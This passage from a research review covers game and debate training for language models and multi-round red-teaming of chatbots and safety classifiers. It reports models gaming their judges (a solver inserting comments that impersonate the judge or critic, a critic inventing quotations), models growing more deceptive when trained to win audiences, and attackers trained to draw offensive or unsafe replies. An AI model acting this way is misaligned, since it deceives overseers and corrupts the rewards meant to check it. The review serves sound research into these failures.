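There is better evidence that specific skills carry over from one game to another. In matches between SPIRAL's single-game models, the one trained on poker won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, a dice game of risk that none of them had trained on. The one trained on tic-tac-toe did best at Snake, which also depends on position. Carrying a skill over to a similar game is a smaller step than carrying it over to algebra. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), which examines the internals of game-trained models, raises the possibility that reinforcement learning strengthens responses to superficial features of the prompt without producing genuine reasoning.

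A duller explanation is *format*. A benchmark counts an answer only if the scoring program can find it, and a game teaches a model to finish its reasoning and state one clear choice. Several numbers fit this explanation well:

- Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, SPIRAL's base model won 0.2% of Pig Dice games. The ordinary instruction-tuned version won 97.6% with no game training, and every game-trained version did at least as well. A player that loses almost every game of dice is probably failing to make legal moves.
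- Before training, OctoThinker scored 22.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would get about 25%. After self-play it scored 33.8%. Chance could explain a shortfall that small, but so could unreadable answers.
- In Yuan and colleagues' single-model tests, one multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, AQUA, rose from 39.80 to 52.00. It supplies about 85% of the net gain over the seven benchmarks. The untrained model already scored 80.71 on AQUA inside the debate system, so it could do much of the mathematics all along.

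Yuan and colleagues tried to separate format from reasoning by classifying failures in the debate system. Formatting mistakes, repetition and similar faults fell by about 7%, while failures such as ignoring another debater or straying from the task fell by 11.5%. Better formatting was therefore only part of the improvement. Format is also a weaker explanation for models that already answered questions properly, and those models gained less.

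Longer reasoning can't explain much of SPAG's result, even though models often do better when they write out more steps. Seven of the eight benchmarks were multiple choice, the main scores did not use step-by-step prompting, and the models' lines in the game became shorter over training. In SPIRAL, responses stayed at roughly 1,300 to 1,500 characters while the general reasoning score rose from 40% to 47%.

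SPIRAL also tested training without a correction that compares each reward with the average for that role in that game. The model gradually stopped writing out its thoughts, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. Some written reasoning is evidently necessary for these models, even if more of it isn't the source of the gains. In Vision-Zero, by contrast, the InternVL models' text in the voting stage grew from about 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 400, so longer text could partly explain the gains there.

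### Would any reinforcement learning have done the same?

Some models improve at mathematics even when their rewards are meaningless. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, when trained with random rewards, and 29.1 points when trained with correct ones. A researcher who saw only the 21.4-point gain might well have attributed it to whatever task the model was practising.

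The review describes three competing explanations for why meaningless rewards can improve a model. First, clipping, a common rule that limits the size of each update, may amplify habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Second, the model may have seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model towards retrieving memorised answers. The third explanation is that strong models from any family can improve this way, and that the bias from clipping is too small to matter.

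The question is still open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the wording and layout of the prompt, which can change the starting score from which researchers measure a gain. The effect also appears in OLMo-2, an open model from another family. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a version of it with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. Its final accuracy depended sharply on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the tokens. The researchers' explanation is that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

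Game training is open to the same suspicion, since game prompts also require the model to reason and then commit to an answer. SPIRAL responds by comparing opponents. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse. Training against a fixed Gemini model helped at first, then levelled off as the model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%. With self-play, the model kept improving, and each version won about half its games against a slightly earlier one.

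This is good evidence that the opponent matters, but weaker evidence that the rewards must be meaningful, because a random opponent does not make the rewards random. Good play still beats a random opponent more often than bad play does, and once the model wins nearly every game, it has little left to learn from. Yuan and colleagues also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents, and found that a model trained against a fixed poker opponent scored zero on every other game. They did not run that comparison on reasoning benchmarks.

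Other results count against the simplest version of the objection. Gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME competition, which is too recent for many models to have memorised. On the same competition, SPIRAL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 6.2% to 13.3%, or to 15.6% with poker alone, but these gains amount to only two or three problems out of 30. In Vision-Zero, training with real rewards on mathematics questions changed the InternVL averages by only +0.5 and −0.4 points, while training on the game raised both by more than 1.5, so not every kind of reinforcement learning helped those models equally.

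The most direct test would keep the same games, prompts and starting model but assign the reward by coin toss. If reasoning scores still rose about as much as they do when the winner is rewarded, the contest would be adding little beyond practice at writing out reasoning. SPIRAL, MARSHAL and Vision-Zero do not include this test among their main controls, though each could add it by changing only the reward.

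## Does debating before a judge make a model more truthful or only more persuasive?

Debate training rewards whichever of two opposed models persuades a weaker judge, so it favours honest arguments only if they tend to win. Success could mean that the judge reaches the right verdict more often, that the model's own answers become more accurate, or that the model stops trying to mislead. Experiments have found modest gains in the first two, but the evidence on the third is worse.

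### Why a lie ought to lose

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the hypothesis that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. A liar has to keep a whole account consistent, while the opponent only has to find one flaw and show it to the judge.

Suppose two debaters are arguing about why a captain in a story turned her ship back to port. They have read the story, but the judge can't see it. One debater says that she feared a storm. The other says that the ship was out of fuel, and quotes the story: "The needle stood at empty." The judge starts to favour the second answer. The first debater then quotes the whole sentence: "The needle stood at empty, as it had since the gauge broke in March." A program confirms that both quotations come from the story, and the judge can now see that the needle wasn't evidence that the ship was out of fuel. The second debater will lose unless it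 finds another passage about fuel.

Real debates are often less clear-cut. In a sample from Arnesen and colleagues, the debaters argued over why a family was travelling together. One quoted a relative's plan to build up a community on a new planet, and the other quoted the grandfather's boast that he had made a hundred million dollars. Each then accused the other of misreading the quotation, so the judge had to interpret two genuine passages.

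When a dispute is too big for the judge, the debaters in OpenAI's account of the proposal narrow it to simpler and simpler factual disagreements until the judge can settle one directly. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, suggests how much debate could help a judge. A judge with limited time and one adviser can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check. Irving and colleagues show that with two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

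A board game shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose the claim is that White can force a win within 20 moves, and Black has 30 possible replies to each move. To prove this by listing every line of play, a single adviser would have to cover about $30^{20}$ lines, a number with 30 digits. In a debate, the "yes" side chooses White's moves, the "no" side chooses Black's, and the judge follows one line of play and checks who won. If White can force a win, the "yes" side has a winning move at every step. Otherwise, the "no" side has a reply that defeats the claim.

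The argument assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never misreads the final position. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxes the first assumption. It treats the debate as a game in which one player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts the claim, and the other's is one minus that probability. For problems its protocols cover, the player with the correct answer has a strategy that earns the higher expected payoff against any opponent and runs within a fixed limit on computing time. The result doesn't show that training will find this strategy.

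In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, two agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This setting was very favourable to the honest agent, because nobody can dispute a revealed pixel.

### Training debaters on short stories

Arnesen and colleagues ran the contest in language, using hard multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based on short stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the opponent's, then a second speech in response. The debaters were versions of Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The judge was a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger OpenAI model whose only disadvantage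 was that it had no access to the story.

If $r(y)$ is the judge's average confidence in the speaker's side after debates that continue from speech $y$, the training's target preference between two speeches for that side is

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,[r(y_0) - r(y_1)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Debate training uses $\gamma = 7$. If one speech leads to 80% confidence and another leads to 60%, the formula gives $\sigma(7 \times 0.2) = \sigma(1.4) \approx 0.80$, so training moves the model towards preferring the first speech by about four to one. Ordinary direct preference optimisation records only which speech was better, so a narrow advantage would count as much as a large one. The researchers ran two rounds of the debate training, adding 7,512 pairs of speeches each time.

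The model's win rate in debates against other versions of itself rose from 31% before this stage to 67% after it. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it read debates by the fully trained model rather than the starting model.

For comparison, the researchers trained models for *consultancy*, in which one model argues alone for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. This is a pessimistic version of ordinary training on human approval, where nobody points out what the model has left out. After training, the consultant persuaded the judge about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

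Part of debate's advantage came simply from letting the judge hear both sides. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by giving the judge speeches from two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. These are average accuracies over the versions they tested:

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each side, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
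| A consultant for each side, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one consultant, and seven of those points remained when neither debater could answer the other. Debates with only one speech per side, which left no chance for refutation, also led to verdicts as accurate as those from longer debates. Refutation hardly mattered here, although it was supposed to be the reason debate works.

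Competition may still have improved the training. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting model, whereas the consultant quoted about 70% fewer, although that figure was noisy. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first. The researchers also used GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, as a second judge. Win rates under GPT-4o and the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants, so the consultants had probably learned more about the training judge's quirks.

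None of this made the debater itself more truthful. In every debate, one copy of the model had to defend a wrong answer, and the training rewarded it for defending that answer well. The judge benefited because better arguments on both sides helped the true answer slightly more than the wrong one.

### Training a solver and a critic

A model that can choose what to defend can benefit from being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave a model that choice in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward). Their solver, Alice, answers a competition mathematics problem, and a critic, Bob, reads her solution and argues against it. Both are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller Google model whose weights stay fixed.

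The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If six votes favour her, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. In this game, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. They compared it with training Alice alone before the same judge, and with training her directly on the correct answers.

Alice's best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% when trained without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with the answer key. The two-point gain is small, and the paper's 99.87% probability that debate is better is too high, as stated in its appendix, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

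The bigger difference appeared later in training. Without Bob, the critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and did so in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob, Alice did not develop these tricks, her accuracy stayed near its peak, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed about the same.

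Slower learning may explain some of this stability. The debate runs used a learning rate a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A baseline trained equally slowly would help separate the two explanations. Some evidence suggests that Bob's learning matters too. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice gave no better results than having no critic.

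The reward affected the two players' honesty very differently. When the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, she eventually ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because a correct solution was an easier way to win. Bob could earn more only by creating doubt. His standard instructions told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but although he often conceded early in training, he rarely did so later, and he ended up with the same adversarial habits as a critic instructed to attack.

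Bob also needed a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training teaches players to fool the judge unless the designer restrains them. They also discuss a concurrent experiment with a Qwen model, in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

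### How much depends on the judge

To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims.

Letting Alice write a rebuttal raised solver accuracy under the weakened judge to nearly the level reached under the standard judge without one. The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations against Bob, so the extra round improved the solutions and the verdicts without making the argument more honest.

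A lack of knowledge was probably not the model's main obstacle. In a separate test, the researchers trained Bob with the answer key. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but made only slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes may have been too noisy to learn from.

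Experiments that use debate without training the debaters suggest a similar conclusion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems, and found that a critic helped only when it was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference.

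Debate may help human judges more than it helps weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but barely changed with a lone consultant (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The contrast is less impressive because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve.

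When language models judged the same debates, reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

Carro and colleagues also let panels of models discuss their verdicts. In panels of three copies of the same model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest the first result could challenge the idea that lies are harder to defend than the truth. But these judges were giving way to a majority after the debate, so the result is weak evidence on whether a skilled debater can sustain a lie.

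### Training the judge as well

If the judge stays fixed, the players can learn to exploit its weaknesses during training. In *prover-verifier games*, the judge is trained too. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover learned to get incorrect ones accepted. They repeated the cycle, so each new verifier faced more practised deception.

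The prover-verifier game was designed to make a model's reasoning *legible*, meaning clear and easy to check. A model rewarded only for correct final answers has no incentive to explain itself, and its solutions can become harder to check as its accuracy improves. But when legibility is rewarded too, a correct solution earns little if the small verifier can't follow it, so the prover may avoid methods that would solve harder problems.

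During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful prover's explanations also became clearer, and people checking its solutions under time pressure became better at judging them, even though the provers had trained only against a small model. The same people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, as its falsehoods became more convincing.

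Prover-verifier training requires knowing which solutions are correct, both to train the verifier and to reward the provers. It therefore suits mathematics problems with an answer key. Debate is meant for questions without one, so the designer can't correct the judge's errors in the same way.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In some debates, one player divides a claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to challenge. In such a debate, even a perfect judge can't help an honest debater who knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses these *obfuscated arguments*, and uses testing for prime numbers as an example.

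Two debaters could argue about whether a number with several hundred digits is prime when it is in fact the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the range where the smaller factor could lie into 1,000 intervals, and claims for each interval that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these claims is false but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking it. The dishonest debater may not know which one it is either.

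In *prover-estimator debate*, the second player becomes an estimator, which gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to pick one. In the example, it can assign 0.999 to every interval. The chances of error then add up to one expected false claim, which is consistent with the estimator knowing that the number is not prime but being unable to locate the factor. The first player, the prover, then chooses the claim where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the debate continues there. A prover that can't tell the false claim from the true ones can't reliably choose the estimator's one large error, and on each true claim the estimate is off by only 0.001.

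The protocol guarantees an honest prover a positive expected reward only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the main one. The argument from 1,000 intervals is not stable, because raising every estimate from 0.999 to 1 would change the conclusion from certainly not prime to certainly prime. A prover with a true claim but only an unstable argument for it is therefore not assured of winning. The protocol's usefulness depends on whether most true claims that matter have stable arguments, which is an open question.

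Guan and Hou (2026, *When Debate Fails*) tried to train models to play this game on QuALITY. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, with separate copies for the prover and the estimator, and had stronger models check the final claims. The estimator's penalty was the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). If a claim turns out true, the penalty is 0.01 for an estimate of 0.9 and 0.25 for an estimate of 0.5.

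Neither player learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and its prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover also stayed very close to the model it started from, so the experiment can't show where the incentives would have led it. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-weight model, the smaller claims had little to do with the main one, and the estimates were all near 0.5. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. They also list small models, shallow debates and noisy checking as limitations, any of which could explain the failure too. They did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say that the results do not refute the protocol.

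### Do models learn to deceive when deception wins?

Outside debate, there is direct evidence that competing for approval can make models less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences in three settings:

| Setting | Competitive gain | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
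| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became more deceptive even when instructed to remain truthful, much as Bob stopped acting as an honest broker. These increases are relative, so the largest could have started from a low base, and simulated audiences may reward different things from real ones. Still, one would expect this pattern if misleading messages sometimes win and honesty does not affect the reward.

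Supporters of debate can reply that it adds an opponent with a reason to expose the deception. Kenton and colleagues' results partly support them, since Alice stopped impersonating the judge once Bob was there to object. But someone also has to expose the critic's lies. In the basic version of their game, Bob speaks last, so against the weakened judge he could invent quotations and Alice had no chance to deny them. A program that checked quotations, like the one in the story about the ship, would catch invented quotations but not a misleading argument built from genuine ones.

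Word games raise the same concern, because the attacker in Adversarial Taboo does better by hiding its purpose. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether SPAG training taught their models to bluff or cheat.

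## What happens when attacker and defender are trained one at a time?

In sequential safety training, researchers train an attacker against a fixed defender, collect the prompts that worked, retrain the defender on them, and repeat. They developed this procedure mainly between 2022 and 2024, whereas later games train the attacker and defender together. The models in the sequential experiments are now old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how current chatbots perform, but the problems the researchers encountered remain.

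### Attacking a chatbot that does not learn

Perez and colleagues carried out only the first half of the procedure. Their attacker was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, and their defender was a chatbot built on Gopher. They gave the attacker the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it wrote 500,000 different questions. The chatbot answered them all, and a smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned as a classifier, estimated the probability that each answer was offensive. The classifier flagged 18,444 answers, or 3.7%.

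The researchers then used these failures to build stronger attackers. One method showed the attacker five earlier questions as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive answers. Another fine-tuned it on the successful questions. Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned attacker and gave each question the reward

$$-\log\big(1 - r(x, y)\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the classifier's probability that answer $y$ to question $x$ is offensive. An answer rated at 50% earns 0.69 and one rated at 90% earns 2.30.

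With the weakest KL penalty, the trained attacker drew offensive answers to more than 40% of its questions. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what someone would do if nobody could see them often worked. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and difficult as those written by paid human adversaries. The human questions were themselves offensive more often (36%, against at most 19% for reinforcement learning), so people and the attacker probably found somewhat different faults.

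### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

Ma and colleagues give another example of this narrowing, known as mode collapse. An attacker trained against a fixed defender wrote 54.7% of its prompts about stealing and 23.1% about killing.

Suppose an attacker trained against a fixed defender can choose among several kinds of attack, and kind $i$ succeeds with probability $q_i$. If the attacker uses kind $i$ with probability $p_i$ and gets a reward of 1 for each success, its expected reward is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. The attacker maximises this sum by always using the kind with the highest $q_i$, even if the next best is nearly as good.

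A KL penalty softens the result. The best choice is then

$$p_i \propto p_i^{\text{ref}} \, e^{q_i/\beta},$$

where $p_i^{\text{ref}}$ is how often the reference model uses that kind of attack and $\beta$ is the price of drifting from it. Take two kinds that the reference model uses equally often, with success rates of 50% and 40%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the attacker should use the better one 2.7 times as often as the other. At $\beta = 0.02$, it should use it 148 times as often. Raising the penalty restores variety, but it also ties the attacker to a reference model that may be bad at attacking.

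The formula assumes that every success rate is known. In practice, the attacker learns only from prompts it has tried, so it can settle on the first successful prompts it finds and never try others that would work equally well. Ma and colleagues describe this as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. The success rate was supposed to measure how well the attacker finds weaknesses, but the attacker can raise it just as well by exploiting one weakness repeatedly.

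A defender that learned to handle questions about stealing would stop them from paying, which is the main argument for training both players.

### Rewarding new attacks

It is also possible to discourage repetition while the defender stays fixed. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained the attacker $\mu$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\mu(x \mid z)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(x \mid z)} - \lambda_E \log \mu(x \mid z) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)\Big].$$

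Here $z$ is the text given to the attacker, $x$ is the prompt it writes, and $R(y)$ is the toxicity of the defender's reply. The next term is the usual KL penalty. The term with weight $\lambda_E$ is an *entropy bonus*, which is larger for prompts the attacker was less likely to write. A prompt with probability 0.5 adds $0.69\lambda_E$ to the reward, and one with probability 0.001 adds $6.9\lambda_E$.

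The last two terms reward novelty. $B_{\text{words}}$ falls when a prompt shares short sequences of words with earlier prompts. $B_{\text{meaning}}$ falls when the prompt's *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, points in a similar direction to those of earlier prompts. Both terms compare the prompt with everything the attacker has written so far in training, so a successful prompt receives less reward each time the attacker repeats it, much as it would against a defender that learns.

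Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model with 137 million weights, as the attacker. When the defender was another GPT-2 continuing film reviews, the novelty rewards made the attacks more varied without making them less successful. Against models trained to follow instructions, including one with 7 billion weights, the attacks were more varied and more successful. Rewarding variety in the defender's replies worked less well, because old prompts could still produce varied replies.

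However, these rewards measure differences between texts, and ten prompts with different topics and wording can still exploit the same weakness. Improving the attacker also doesn't improve the defender until someone retrains the defender.

### Repeating the cycle

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) completed the procedure and repeated it. Both players began as Meta's LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers wrote about 2,400 seed prompts and used 1,700 for training and the rest for testing.

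In each round, the attacker receives prompts that succeeded in the previous round and writes similar ones. The defender answers them, and two reward models (models trained to score replies) rate each answer for safety and helpfulness. When an answer is unsafe, the attacker trains on turning the old prompt into the new one. When an answer scores well on both safety and helpfulness, the defender trains on it. The helpfulness score keeps out bare refusals. Both players learn through ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning.

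The defender's violation rate, the share of answers that the safety model rated unsafe, changed as follows:

| Prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval, the researchers' own test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic Harmless, a public test set | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

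The last row shows that the attacker succeeded slightly more often in round 2 than before, although the defender had become safer on both fixed test sets. After that, the attacker succeeded less often. Ge and colleagues stopped after round 4 because too few attacks were succeeding to provide training data for another round. They suggested that further progress would need other kinds of attack or human red teamers. The low success rate could mean that the defender had few weaknesses left, or only that this attacker could not find the ones that remained.

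Training the attacker mattered. In a comparison run, a model that wrote new attacks from examples, without updating its weights, produced the weakest attacks and the smallest gain in safety. Attacks that add an optimised string of odd characters were the strongest in the first round but lost their effectiveness once the defender had trained on them. That training did little to help the defender resist attacks in ordinary language.

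Human raters found a smaller improvement than the safety model did. On SafeEval, they judged 17.2% of answers unsafe before training and 8.0% after, a reduction of about half, compared with 85% by the safety model's figures. At least some of this gap comes from the safety model's ordinary errors, because it also gave ChatGPT, which had no part in this training, a lower violation rate than people did (2.9% against 5.7%). The trained model may also have overfit to the safety model, which chose the training data.

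Helpfulness fell slightly. Scores on the researchers' own test of harmless requests were 3 to 4% lower after round 4 than after round 1, and scores on a public test barely changed. Later work such as *MTSA* (2025) extends multi-round red teaming to longer conversations and uses MART as a baseline.

### Alternating updates as a game

MART has no single objective that both players optimise. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, gave them one. With attacker $\mu$ and defender $\nu$, it is

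$$\max_{\nu}\min_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - D(x)\Big],$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the safety score of reply $y$ and $D(x)$ is higher for prompts unlike earlier ones. The attacker looks for unusual prompts that draw unsafe replies. In round $t$, the updates are

$$\nu_t = \arg\max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_{t-1}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\nu_{t-1})\Big],$$

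$$\mu_t = \arg\min_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu_{t-1}}[r(x,y)] - D(x)\Big] + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_{t-1}).$$

As in SPAG, the KL terms limit the size of each update. The paper prints the attacker's KL term with a minus sign, presumably by mistake, since that would reward large updates. In the experiments, both players were Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights. Training alternated between the two, with 200 steps for the defender followed by 400 for the attacker.

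Zheng and colleagues prove that *exploitability*, the total that the players could gain by each switching to its best reply, is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. The bound therefore halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The proof assumes that each player solves its update exactly. It applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, but the experiments kept only the final policies.

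The constant is also very large. It depends on the number of possible replies, which is about $32{,}000^{512}$ for Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the experiments' limit of 512 tokens. With safety scores between 0 and 1, the proof's bound on the defender's possible gain is then about $\sqrt{10{,}600/T}$. The bound falls below 1, the largest possible gain, only after about 10,600 rounds, or more than six million steps at 600 steps per round. Real training may improve much faster than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't explain why a short run should work.

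The measured attack success rates, in per cent, were these:

| Defender's training | Anthropic red-team prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 30.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 23.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without a learning attacker | 10.9 | 8.3 | 24.1 | 16.7 |
| Alternation | 9.3 | 7.8 | 21.9 | 15.4 |
| Alternation with the diversity reward | 4.5 | 3.4 | 14.4 | 10.4 |

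Alternation alone made little difference. The gap on BeaverTails is half a point on 700 prompts, well within sampling error. Most of the improvement came with the diversity reward. A useful control would have been a defender trained on varied prompts from a frozen attacker, which would separate the effect of variety from that of taking turns. These test sets also contain only harmful prompts, so they don't measure over-refusal.

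The attackers' results are better evidence for alternation. Zheng and colleagues tested each attacker on three other models. For an attacker trained against a fixed defender, the diversity reward lowered the success rate on all three sets of seed prompts, for example from 38.1% to 35.7% on BeaverTails. For an attacker trained in alternation, the reward raised all three rates, from 46.3% to 52.5% on BeaverTails. The researchers suggest that the fixed defender was so easy to beat that an attacker didn't learn anything difficult from it.

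Training the defender as well was not enough to prevent mode collapse. In two samples from the run without a diversity reward, the attacker received a question about a drug and one about explosives, and turned both into nearly the same question about hiding a body. One likely reason is that the defender stayed fixed for 400 steps at a time, so the attacker could keep earning reward by repeating itself, as in the work of Perez and colleagues.

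### A generator against a safety classifier

Alternation can also train the filter that checks messages to and from a chatbot. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained such a filter, DuoGuard, for English, French, German and Spanish. The attacker is a generator with 8 billion weights that rewrites labelled examples in a chosen language, and the defender is a classifier with 0.5 billion weights. Their game is

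$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the rewritten text, $y$ is the label of the original, $\theta$ denotes the classifier's weights and $\phi$ the generator's. The generator's best reply to the current classifier is

$$p_{\phi}(\tilde{x}\mid x,y)\ \propto\ p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{x}\mid x,y)\;p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})^{-1/\beta}.$$

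With $\beta = 1$, a text gets nine times the boost if the classifier gives its correct label a probability of 10% rather than 90%. The classifier's best reply is to estimate how often the generator writes each text with each label.

Deng and colleagues state that, for a suitable $\beta$, these best replies converge linearly to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. This is much faster than the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate above. The result assumes exact best replies among all probability distributions, which the working algorithm only approximates. The generator writes eight versions of each example, and those that fool the classifier are added to the classifier's training set. Direct preference optimisation also trains the generator to make these versions more likely relative to those that fail.

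The generator can also gain by changing the true label. If it rewrites a harmful message into a harmless one, a classifier that correctly calls the result harmless appears to have made a mistake. The researchers try to preserve the labels by using separate instructions for harmful and harmless examples, but this isn't guaranteed to work.

The game directed effort towards the classifier's weak spots. English made up 81% of the original data but only 13% of the examples added in the first round. Scores improved most in Spanish and German, and levelled off in all four languages by the second round.

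DuoGuard's F1 score averaged 74.9 on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for LlamaGuard3, a Meta filter with 8 billion weights. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that are flagged. Much of DuoGuard's lead comes from one benchmark, and without it the averages are 71.6 and 66.4. The lead also reflects the two million carefully chosen examples DuoGuard started with, so its improvement over its own first version is a better measure of what the game added.

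### Going in circles

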